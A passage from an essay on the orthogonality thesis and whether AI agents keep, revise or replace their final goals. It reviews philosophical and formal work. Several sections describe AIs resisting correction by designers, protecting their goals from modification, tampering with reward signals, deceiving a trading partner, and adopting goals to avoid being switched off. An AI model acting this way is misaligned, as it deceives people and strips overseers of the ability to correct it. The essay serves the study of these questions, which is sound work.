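His other argument uses an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers factual questions. If someone connected it to a human-level AI with goal G, the human-level AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and pick the best one for G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. To rule this out, an opponent has to claim that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would stop making good predictions once an AI with the wrong goal used them. Armstrong admits his case is weaker against incompleteness. He says his arguments make the thesis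 more likely for AIs that people could build, but do not prove it.

### What the thesis leaves open

None of this shows that all goals are equally likely. Suppose 99 out of every 100 superintelligent AIs people ever build care about human welfare, and the last one cares about paperclips. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, because it requires only that other combinations of intelligence and goals be possible. Bostrom thinks some goals are easier to give an AI than others, and engineers will aim for some and avoid others. The word "orthogonal" is misleading, since people often use it to mean "uncorrelated". Arguments about what is possible provide little evidence about how strongly intelligence and goals correlate in the systems people build.

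Nor does the thesis imply that a goal stays fixed. Armstrong says explicitly that he is arguing about which agents can exist, and not about how an agent's goals develop over time. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, show why this matters. They distinguish two versions of the thesis. Let C(i, g, e) mean that intelligence i and final goal g are compatible in environment e. Then we have

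strong version: for nearly every pair (i, g), C(i, g, e) holds in every environment e;

weak version: for nearly every pair (i, g), C(i, g, e) holds in at least one environment e.

Their counterexamples are AIs that change their own goals for strategic reasons, for instance so that others will trust them. An AI far more powerful than any other agent has no need to do this. One that faces a few powerful agents might make some changes, and one in ruthless competition with its equals might give up nearly all of its original goal. So the same AI might keep a goal in one environment and lose it in another, which contradicts the strong version but not the weak one. A defender of the strong version could reply that an AI must have had a goal in order to give it up, so its intelligence and that goal were compatible for a while. This reply works only if the thesis is about having a goal at a particular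 moment, not about keeping it.

The thesis also doesn't explain where goals come from. A point on Bostrom's graph might represent an AI whose makers gave it its goal, one that got its goal by accident, or one that thought of the goal itself. If the library AI created its concern for the moths from scratch, it would move to another point. The thesis rules out only the idea that intelligence alone would force this change. If the thesis is true, another AI could be just as intelligent and know just as much about moths without ever caring about them.

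### Can an intelligent agent fail to question its goals?

People often use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI threatens humanity's survival. They claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that an AI of any intelligence could have any goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. The claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense, but that the two don't form a valid argument together.

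One could try to repair the argument by using general intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon answer that general intelligence includes the ability to think about one's goals. Someone brought up to care only about counting sand could come to see that there are better things to do. They consider four ways in which a superintelligence might differ from such a person:

- It cannot reflect on its goals.
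- It can, but never does.
- It reflects on them, but never revises them.
- It revises them, but doesn't act on the new ones.

They think each of these conflicts with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

This fact is weaker evidence than Müller and Cannon suggest. It shows that some intelligent agents revise their goals, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that another could keep a strange goal. To refute the thesis, they would have to show that every generally intelligent agent would eventually give up counting sand.

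The other repair is to use instrumental intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon reply that a chess program with only this kind of intelligence is no threat, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, or that people might switch it off. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. If an AI can look beyond the game and see that it cannot win at Go once somebody turns it off, they ask why it could not also see that some things matter more than winning.

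Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that an AI could consider both thoughts without accepting both. He calls a proposition weakly accessible to an AI if the AI can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is true. By definition, a superintelligence can consider anything that people can. But more intelligence can make a proposition less strongly accessible. For example, a clever agent is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false.

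Häggström applies this to the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For an AI that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. Killing everyone without changing the number of wins would have zero utility, so the AI would rightly reject the proposition.

He also considers the four possibilities. He rules out an AI that cannot reflect on its goals, because a superintelligence can do whatever people can. He rules out one that revises its goals without acting on them, because an AI's goals are what it acts to achieve. How often it would reflect is an open question, but he expects it to revise its final goal very rarely, because it would judge any proposed change by the goal it already has.

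A critic could complain that Häggström's treatment of "negative utility" assumes nothing has value beyond what an agent happens to want. He anticipates this and tries defining the term independently of the AI's goal, for example as a fall in the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The AI could then agree that killing everyone has negative utility but still do it because it cares about Go. It would change its mind only if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them acts on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but accepts that it would defeat most of his reply.

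Häggström also admits that part of his reply is somewhat circular. A biologist had asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did switch, its goal all along would have been the broader one of making paperclips until it found something worthier. That answer presupposes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of making paperclips. It could also be used to explain away any change of goal.

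Häggström suggests that people change their final goals because they are confused about what they want, whereas the AIs he describes know exactly what they want. If he is right, an agent's willingness to revise its goals depends on how well defined those goals are, not on how intelligent the agent is. A superintelligence with vague or conflicting goals might then reconsider them as often as people do, and the orthogonality thesis also allows for such an AI.

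### Must a superintelligence be moral?

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, David Chalmers contrasted Hume's and Kant's views of how values relate to intelligence. If Hume is right, a machine's values are independent of its intelligence, so its makers can try to choose them. If Kant is right, they will have less control, but the machine's values will improve as it becomes more rational. Chalmers also accepted that a superintelligence could have purely instrumental intelligence.

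One reason to side with Kant is that cleverer people seem to reason better about everything, including morality. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong reads the history of science differently, citing the humane Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons experiments on prisoners. Both rely on anecdotes about humans, and a correlation between intelligence and morality in humans might not extend to machines.

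Dung reports a more detailed argument from the philosopher Peter Railton, who points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to notice what matters morally and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other. If so, removing moral sensitivity from a highly intelligent system might damage its other abilities. This would make an immoral superintelligence unlikely, though not impossible.

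Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning isn't the same as caring about morality. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. If it concluded that its goal wasn't a good one, it would have no motive to change it. Dung says this defence relies on the claim that only things that serve a superintelligence's existing goals can motivate it. Nagel rejected a similar claim about people, so the defence depends on something close to the Humean view that Bostrom hoped to do without.

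Dung also considers an argument from metaethics, with assumptions much like those of Häggström's Tall Order. It assumes that there are knowable moral truths and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, a claim called moral internalism. A superintelligence would then know the moral truths and be motivated to follow them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these opinions were independent, about 27% would accept or lean towards both. Dung expects the overlap to be smaller, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

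Dung doesn't think the argument works even if both views are true. Some people discuss morality expertly and never feel moved by it. Internalists accept this but say that these people aren't making genuine moral judgements, because a genuine one would motivate them. So if a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it hadn't really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

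An internalist could answer that the superintelligence has missed something about killing, and that a superintelligence shouldn't miss anything. But this assumes that instrumental intelligence comes with this kind of understanding, which Bostrom denies.

Dung finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system learns to earn a numerical reward. Engineers can train a system to become excellent at earning almost any reward. Some video-game systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this scored points, even though it made no sense as a way to play. Dung suggests that the reward determines such a system's final goal. Goal misgeneralisation is an exception, but the examples still show that a system can be very good at something pointless.

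As Dung says, they don't show that an AI could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks whatever reward it is given. He thinks refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or acquire certain abilities.

### Could intelligence work without values?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence does depend on values, because an agent without them would not know what to think about. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. In a game of 60 turns, that makes

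30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. The number of 500-word answers that a language model could compose from a vocabulary of 10,000 words is far larger:

10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰.

No computer could work through all of an agent's options and rank them. Outside a game or a text, there isn't even a fixed list. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, tree roots and sunspots, every way of dealing with each of them, and all the side effects.

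The frame problem is how an agent can pick out what is relevant without first examining everything that might be. Heylighen answers that values act as filters. An animal's senses already favour dangers and opportunities, so it doesn't build a neutral picture of its surroundings and then evaluate it. He argues that language models avoid the problem by choosing plausible continuations of a text instead of comparing every possible one. They learn what is plausible from human writing, which reflects what people care about as well as what they know. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He thinks there is no chance that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest human flesh as a raw material.

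As an objection to what is *possible*, this argument shows that no agent in our world could maximise a utility function by checking every option. Armstrong already accepts that AIXI could not exist. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense requires only skill at finding good plans, not an exhaustive search.

Such skill also seems to require some sense of what is worth considering, but that sense need not be humane. Chess programs outplay every human without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, partly because they can estimate which positions are promising, meaning likely to lead to a win. If their designers had rewarded losing, the programs would have learned to look for different positions.

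Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world, and that only something as rich as human writing can teach an AI what is relevant outside it. Nobody has shown this, and even if it were true, an agent could use a human sense of relevance for inhumane ends, as a swindler uses his knowledge of what matters to his victims. Heylighen himself warns that people may ask language models for help making bombs, and that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He proposes training models to refuse such things, which would hardly be necessary if understanding human values guaranteed acting on them.

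His argument is more convincing about what is *likely*. An AI that learns from human writing will probably pick up many human concerns along with its knowledge, so it is unlikely to start out caring only about paperclips. If the library AI had learned this way, it would probably have absorbed some human attitudes to rare animals before it encountered a moth. Those attitudes would make the AI more likely to start protecting the colony for the colony's own sake, but they would also make it harder to show that the goal was new.

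## Would an agent ever have reason to replace its final goal?

An AI might also acquire a new final goal later, by rewriting the one it started with. Many writers on AI argue that a rational agent would hardly ever do this, because it would have to judge the new goal by the old one. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who rejects this reasoning, calls it the finality argument. If the argument is sound, the library AI would not choose to value moths for their own sake unless valuing them helped with the catalogue.

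### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips and is considering whether to rewrite itself so that it wants only staples. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make 100 paperclips. If it switches, its future self will devote itself to staples, and it expects only 5 paperclips, from wire already in the machine. Its current utility function u counts paperclips, so

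expected u if it keeps its goal = 100,

expected u if it switches = 5,

and it keeps its goal.

Switching might also produce a thousand staples. An agent that already wanted staples would find this a strong reason to switch, but the AI making the decision doesn't want any. As Häggström points out, the AI needs a criterion for what makes one goal better than another, and since it is still only thinking about the change, the criterion it has is the old goal. In general, an agent that maximises expected utility will replace u with another function v only if

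E[u | replace u with v] > E[u | keep u].

An agent would rarely have reason to replace its final goal, because an agent that pursues a goal usually achieves more of it than one that pursues something else.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro concluded in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot that wants to win at chess and resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Other changes could be much worse by the agent's current standard. If a malicious arsonist gave a book-loving AI the goal of burning books, the AI would work against what it had wanted before.

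Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for the instrumental goal of keeping one's final goals unchanged. It covers only final goals, because an intelligent agent will keep changing its instrumental goals as it learns more. He considers it more fundamental than survival in one respect, since a program that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect the original, provided the copies still have its goals.

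A second form of the finality argument is that no higher goal exists to justify replacing a final goal. A runner might drop her training plan because a different one would prepare her better for a race. She can compare the two plans because both serve a further goal. A final goal doesn't serve a further goal, so an agent seems to have no standard by which to judge it inadequate.

This second form is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that only an agent's goals can give it reasons, which moral realists such as Parfit deny. They would say that if wetlands really matter more than paperclips, an agent has a reason to care about wetlands whatever it wants. The first form assumes only that the agent in fact chooses by its current utility function. The second form also overlooks agents with several final goals, which might revise one in light of the others. Bostrom notes that people sometimes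 want to change some of their final goals because these conflict. And an agent may not need a higher goal to have a reason to replace its final goal. In the first form, keeping the goal is only a means to achieving it, and sometimes replacing it works better.

### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize the first form. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and either the utility function or the policy it will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every possible history of events. The agent can make any modification at any time, which gives it more power than a real agent would have.

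One of the paper's examples is a general-purpose AI that plays chess through a text interface. The designers want it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and each game counts for 90% as much as the one before. Winning every game from now on would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose also that the AI wins half its games while it cares about winning, but only one in a hundred once it doesn't care which moves it makes. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the options as follows.

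| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | How it expects its future self to play | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever one it will have by then | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | As well as now, whatever it changes | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The current one | According to whatever policy it will then have | 5 | 0.1 |

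The hedonistic agent uses the command because it wants its future self to rate things highly, and a function that always returns 1 rates everything highly. Afterwards it may care only about surviving and preventing anyone from restoring its old goal. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that changing itself will change what it does, so it is indifferent to the command and might use it, or damage its own circuits, by accident. The realistic agent foresees that the command would make it stop trying to win, which is bad by its current standard, so it leaves its goal alone.

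Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications, whereas the new result covers every optimal policy, including those that settle ties at random. But they admit that the realistic agent's good performance by its original utility function is nearly a tautology, because that function is built into the agent's definition. Their more informative finding is that the finality argument fails for the other two agents. An agent can maximise expected utility in some sense and still have a reason to change its goal, or no reason to keep it.

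The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its goal, because it concerns only what the agent does. A realistic agent could replace its utility function with a different one that always leads to actions that are equally good by the old standard. For example, an AI that wants to win at chess might come to want only to make the moves that such an AI would make. It would then play exactly as before, but with a new final goal.

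Everitt and colleagues assume that utility functions do not depend on modifications, so no agent in the model cares what goals it has. They also assume that what the agent observes after an action does not depend on how it has modified itself. This excludes worlds in which others learn the agent's goal and treat the agent differently as a result. The model also ignores the resources needed to store a complicated goal. Most known exceptions to the finality argument involve something these assumptions leave out.

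### When the old goal recommends a change

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists three exceptions and attributes them all to the physical existence of an AI's utility function. The AI may have preferences about the function, as about any other object, the function takes up storage, and other agents may be able to inspect it. Bostrom's list is similar, but he distinguishes two ways in which other agents can matter.

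Suppose the library AI's utility function includes a long clause about cataloguing papyri, although the library owns none. Suppose also that storing the clause uses computing power that could otherwise complete 0.001 of the catalogue, that there is a one in 10,000 chance a papyrus will ever arrive, and that mishandling it would be as bad as losing 0.5 of the catalogue. The expected benefit of keeping the clause is then only 0.00005 of the catalogue, less than the 0.001 gained by deleting it, so the AI should delete it. This simplifies its final goal but adds nothing to it.

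An agent may also have a goal about its own goals. Omohundro imagines an AI whose utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function equals zero. It would do best by overwriting that function with zero, though he doubts anyone would want to build such a system. Bostrom gives a more familiar example, an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. If it succeeds, it will value the welfare of others for its own sake because it wanted to become an agent that does.

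Bostrom compares this with deciding to have a child. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting that she will come to love it for its own sake. She may want to become a person who cares about someone else in that way, or she may want the experience and social role of a parent and accept the change in her goals as part of it. In either case, she has a present reason to do something that she expects will give her a new final goal.

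An agent may also have reason to change its final goal because other agents use its goals to predict what it will do. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an AI that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though taking revenge would set back its other goals, and shows the new function to a potential attacker. The attacker now has reason to believe the threat, so the AI may never need to carry it out.

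Others may also care about an agent's goals themselves, apart from what the agent does. For example, a donor might support only libraries whose AI loves poetry, even if loving poetry made no difference to the AI's work. The library AI would then have a reason to love poetry. It might also adopt a goal because having that goal would annoy someone, if annoying that person served its present goal.

Omohundro adds some cases in which an agent accepts a change to its goals to avoid something worse. A very poor AI might take payment to start valuing a marketer's products, and one that has lost a war might give up some of its goals so its conquerors don't destroy it.

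Bostrom's last case depends on evidential decision theory, according to which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news. An AI might believe that many similar AIs exist elsewhere and tend to make the same choices it does. Adopting a goal of helping them would then be evidence that they had adopted a goal of helping it. Bostrom notes that the AI could get the same result without changing its goal, by choosing at each moment to act as if it had the altruistic one.

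This is a difficulty for the other social cases too. An AI has reason to replace its final goal only if having the new goal would bring it something that acting as though it had the goal would not.

### A promise that pays

Miller and colleagues use a game between an AI and Alice to explain why it might not be enough. Alice can be nice or mean to the AI. The AI would rather she were nice, and promises her a reward if she is. Suppose the AI wants only paperclips and the payoffs are as follows.

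| What happens | Alice's payoff | Paperclips | Paperclips, minus 50 for a broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is mean | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Alice is nice and gets the reward | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Alice is nice and gets nothing | −10 | 100 | 50 |

Once Alice has been nice, an AI that values only paperclips does better by breaking its promise, because it then gets 100 paperclips instead of 80. Alice can predict this. She expects to end up with −10 if she is nice and 0 if she is mean, so she is mean, and the AI gets 20 paperclips. The AI might sincerely intend to keep the promise when it makes it, but it knows that it will no longer have a reason to do so once Alice has been nice.

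Now suppose the AI subtracts 50 from its utility whenever it breaks a promise, and lets Alice see the change. After she has been nice, paying her is worth 80 to it and cheating her only 50, so it will pay. Any penalty above 20 would have been enough. Alice now expects 10 if she is nice, so she is nice, and the AI gets 80 paperclips. It had reason to make the change because its old utility function ranked 80 paperclips above the 20 it would otherwise have got.

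The AI would do better still if it could fool Alice, since cheating her would bring it 100 paperclips. If she would see through the deception with probability q, and be mean if she did, the AI can expect

100(1 − q) + 20q = 100 − 80q

paperclips from trying. This is less than 80 only if q is more than one quarter, so the AI has reason to change its goal only if Alice is fairly good at detecting lies. Miller and colleagues therefore expect agents to look for evidence of a real change that is hard to fake, and some AIs to make their own goals easier to read. They think an AI will want to change its utility function mainly when the change serves its old goal, the behaviour of others matters to it, and others can at least partly observe what it values.

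An AI in this position may have less drastic options than replacing its goal. It could hand the reward to a lawyer in advance, or rely on its reputation if it expects to deal with many people like Alice. Miller and colleagues agree that reputation would sometimes be enough, but not when a single betrayal brings a large gain. They add that an AI that can rewrite its own goals has less to lose by ruining its reputation, since it can win back people's trust with another rewrite. People might therefore trust its good record less.

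The goals that help an agent in this way can be strange. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies who want to hurt it. It makes itself hate green paperclips and ensures that the enemies can see this. They then produce large numbers of green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its old goal of maximising paperclips.

### The ultimatum

Häggström imagines a case in which an AI gives up its goal entirely. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The kidnapper reads the maximiser's source code, so the maximiser cannot pretend to comply. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden,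 while the two AIs preserve ecosystems elsewhere.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser is offered a heap of paperclips in exchange for giving up its final goal. It will accept if that leads to more paperclips than refusing. It will no longer care about the heap by the time the heap exists, but that is no reason to refuse, because its old goal was for paperclips to exist, not for it to enjoy them.

Häggström notes that the case works under both classical decision theories, evidential and causal, the latter of which tells an agent to choose the action with the best effects. It doesn't seem to work under functional decision theory, which is newer, more controversial and partly motivated by cases of blackmail. Roughly, an agent that follows this theory asks what would happen if its way of deciding produced a given answer. A paperclip maximiser that would refuse every such ultimatum is a poor target,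 and a kidnapper who can read its code will know this. So whether a rational agent would give up its final goal under threat depends partly on what rationality requires, which is unsettled.

### Are these new goals from scratch?

Alice's AI has acquired a new final goal. It will pay her even when nobody would find out if it didn't, and even though it loses 20 paperclips by doing so. It will also judge any further change to its goals by the new one. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AI comes to care about humanity in order to stay switched on. It then worries that its earlier self may have planted a virus to change it back, so it searches itself for the virus and even considers suicide to prevent the relapse.

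The AI didn't create its new goal from scratch in the strict sense, since an older goal explains why the AI adopted it. The modest sense is harder to apply, because a desire for paperclips doesn't contain the idea that promises matter or imply that they are worth keeping for their own sake. But together with the facts about Alice, that desire does imply that the AI should *come to value* keeping them. Anyone who knew the old goal and the payoffs could have worked this out, as with the curator's rule about rare things. So the new goal isn't from scratch in the modest sense either. The goal adopted under the ultimatum is even further from it, because the kidnapper supplied the content.

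This is less clear when goals tie. An AI that loved Alice and one that revered written agreements might have reassured her equally. If either goal would have brought in 80 paperclips, the old goal required the AI to adopt one of them but did not favour either. The AI's own thinking might then have settled which one it adopted. If it took the first on the list, the choice resembles the case in which a stray electrical charge flipped a bit. If it preferred one on reflection, it was responding to something other than paperclips, so it wasn't purely a paperclip maximiser.

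A series of changes can also take an agent somewhere its first goal would never have sent it. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. Suppose it expects 50 paperclips on its own and 60 in the alliance. To secure each other's trust, both AIs adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to the two products:

u₂ = ½ × paperclips + ½ × thumbtacks.

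They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If war would leave 20 of each product and surrender would bring 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips, then under u₂ war is worth 20 and surrender is worth 100, so they surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now wants a universe without paperclips, although it judged each change by the goal it had at the time. By its original goal, war was worth 20 and surrender nothing.

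Miller and colleagues point out that the AI could have prevented this if, when it joined the alliance, it had also made itself strongly averse to any later change that its original goal would reject. Without such a precaution, the finality argument limits each change an agent makes to its goals but not which goal it ends up with, though an earlier goal still motivates each change.

### Häggström's answer to Lindenfors

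The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for this reason must have had a broader goal all along. That is reasonable as a reply about a thought experiment. If we stipulate that an AI cares only about paperclips, the worth of something else cannot attract it.

We can't simply stipulate what a real AI's final goal is. Suppose a factory AI makes paperclips for ten years, learns that its waste is killing a wetland, and stops making paperclips to protect the wetland. For those ten years, it behaved exactly as it would have if it had cared only about paperclips. If the only evidence that it had a broader goal is that it eventually switched, we could have attributed a broader goal to it whatever it had switched to, and the finality argument would not have predicted anything.

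In the ultimatum case, by contrast, Häggström accepts that the AI replaces its goal, because the change serves the paperclip goal. When a change doesn't serve the paperclip goal, he says the AI has a broader goal that the change does serve. Every deliberate change fits one of these descriptions, so it can always be explained by an older goal. Used this way, the finality argument is true by definition, and so it rules out in advance that an agent could deliberately adopt a final goal without serving an earlier one.

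Miller and colleagues, among them Häggström, make the same argument about wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own measure of success. If an AI we thought wanted outcome X instead sets its internal score for X as high as it can, they suggest that we were wrong about its goal, which was to have a high score. Here there may be independent evidence, because engineers could check the code to see whether the AI was choosing actions by their predicted effect on the world or on the score.

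The same kind of evidence could make the finality argument testable. Engineers would have to identify the factory AI's goal before the wetland came up. If they found a function that counts paperclips, a planner that maximises that count and no measure of what is worthwhile, they could predict that the AI would keep making paperclips. Häggström's suggestion of a broader goal could be tested too. If the AI had been waiting for something worthier, its measure of worth should have existed before it learned about the wetland, and should also lead it to give up paperclips for other things that score at least as high as the wetland. If researchers found no sign of this, the broader goal would be a poor explanation, and they would have to consider whether the AI had acquired a new goal.

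### Which agents the argument covers

The finality argument applies to an agent that has a definite goal, foresees how changing that goal would affect its actions, and uses its current goal to decide whether to make the change. Bostrom and Häggström both suspect that people's final goals often change because people don't know precisely what those goals are, so the argument may not apply to people.

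AI systems that learn may not fit this description. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a network, and the network doesn't choose the adjustments, so a system might have every reason to keep its goal and still lose it. Everitt and colleagues set such learning aside. In Q-learning, for example, a system keeps updating its estimates of how much reward each action will bring. They don't count this as self-modification, because the system follows the same overall policy throughout, however much its behaviour changes. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* likewise limits its claims about the goals of advanced AI to a future design with a utility function over states of the world, and excludes the reinforcement learners of its day. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained language models protect their values.

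The argument creates a problem for systems that are supposed to learn what to value. Everitt and colleagues warn that if an AI's utility function changes as it learns, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, because its current function gives it no reason to adopt the next one. It would also resist designers who discovered they had given it the wrong goal and tried to correct it. These predictions hold only if the system judges its future learning by its present goal, and a system could learn for a long time without doing that.

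Omohundro thinks sufficiently powerful systems will come to fit the description whatever their original design. Suppose an agent has circular preferences: it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel between them forever and never be better off by its own standards. A self-improving AI would want to remove such weaknesses, and to state its goals clearly so that its future versions served them. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, calls the theory behind this prediction tentative but finds the criticisms of it far from conclusive.

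Even if Omohundro is right, the finality argument does not show how an AI should make a vague goal precise. Suppose nothing in the library AI's instructions settles whether a genome counts as a text. If the AI decides to write down an exact utility function, it has to include the moths or leave them out. Its present goal does not rank these options, so protecting that goal gives it no reason to prefer either.

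## Can learning about the world change a final goal?

The library AI had to know some genetics before it could wonder whether a genome counts as a text. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that learning can affect goals so deeply that the finality argument fails. In his view, the argument assumes that an agent's beliefs about the world are entirely separate from its final goal, so that learning changes only the beliefs. He replies that an agent's beliefs determine both what it takes its goal to mean and whether it considers the goal valid.

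Totschnig calls an agent fully autonomous if it chooses its own goal, which is roughly what Kant meant by giving oneself the law. Engineers use "autonomous" in a weaker sense. A self-driving car decides when to brake, but people gave it the goal of carrying passengers safely. Totschnig claims only that nobody can rule out a fully autonomous AI, not that anyone can build one today.

### Is an unusable paperclip a paperclip?

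Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that an AI that is supposed to make as many paperclips as possible has to decide what counts as a paperclip. Staples might count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy they snap at first use. Engineers could give the AI a sample and ask for more things like it, but the AI would still have to decide whether to match the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface. A harder case is an object that looks exactly like an ordinary paperclip but could never hold paper, because the AI has turned all the paper and all its potential users into more such objects. If paperclips have to be usable, the AI has a reason to spare some paper and some people.

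Petersen allows for a possible exception. Engineers might describe the object in precise technical terms, such as its alloy, shape and size, and say nothing about its use. The AI could then learn any amount about the world without changing its view of what to make.

Totschnig thinks this exception is unnecessary, because technical terms also depend on theories. Physicists define a metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so anyone who uses the term relies on a theory of light, vacuums and time. If that theory turned out to be badly confused, a goal stated in metres would have to be reinterpreted or might lose its meaning.

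This shows that no such description is guaranteed to survive, but not that goals will usually change much. Physicists have redefined the metre several times, each time keeping its length practically the same. A machine that cut wire into ten-centimetre pieces could carry on as before. People stored water long before anyone knew its chemical formula, and they kept storing the same substance after learning it. A goal is harder to preserve when the new theory has no obvious successor to the old concept.

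### The phlogiston store

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its improved picture of the world no longer contains the concepts used to state its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it needs a new way to tell whether it is succeeding.

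Totschnig mentions phlogiston as an example of an obsolete concept. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things release this substance when they burn, and that charcoal is full of it. Suppose an AI with their beliefs has the goal of storing as much phlogiston as possible. It fills a warehouse with charcoal and keeps flames away. Then it learns from modern chemistry that burning charcoal combines with oxygen and releases no phlogiston. The AI could translate its goal in at least three ways.

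It might take "phlogiston" literally, as the substance that burning things release. There is no such substance, so every plan stores the same amount, namely none. An AI that was certain of this would be indifferent between guarding the charcoal, burning it and switching itself off. But if it thought there was even a tiny probability p that phlogiston exists after all, the expected utility of a plan a would be

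p × E[amount stored | a, phlogiston exists] + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is zero for every plan, so only the first can affect the AI's choice. However small p is, the AI would devote all its efforts to the possibility that modern chemistry is wrong.

Alternatively, it might interpret "phlogiston" as whatever property made charcoal seem full of it, roughly the capacity to burn. It would then keep the charcoal, buy some oil and continue to guard against fire.

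The AI might also ask what its makers wanted phlogiston for. If they wanted to heat their workshop in winter, the AI might burn the charcoal on the first cold night or trade it for an electric heater.

Totschnig compares the choice of how to interpret a goal to the debate about how to read an old constitution. We can go by what its authors meant, or by what they would have meant if they had known what we know. He says a goal about phlogiston is unachievable if we read it as its authors meant it. To read it in light of modern knowledge, we have to work out what other people would have wanted.

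De Blanc mentions that such crises can be avoided by defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's inputs. AIXI, for example, maximises the numbers that arrive through its reward channel. The set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent learns, so such a goal seems to be an exception to Totschnig's claim that every goal remains open to interpretation. De Blanc considers this solution unsatisfactory because the agent's makers care about the outside world, and the agent may find a way to manipulate the signal instead.

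### Translating a utility function

De Blanc's own proposal is to translate the utility function from the old model of the world, O₀, to the new one, O₁. For each state s in the new model, a map φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each state t in the old one. The new utility function U₁ is then an average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s)U₀(t).

The map φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close. De Blanc also uses a second map, ψ, from the old model to the new one.

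To test a pair of maps, the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. The translated result should match what the new model predicts directly. The agent runs the same test in the other direction and also checks that both models predict the same observations.

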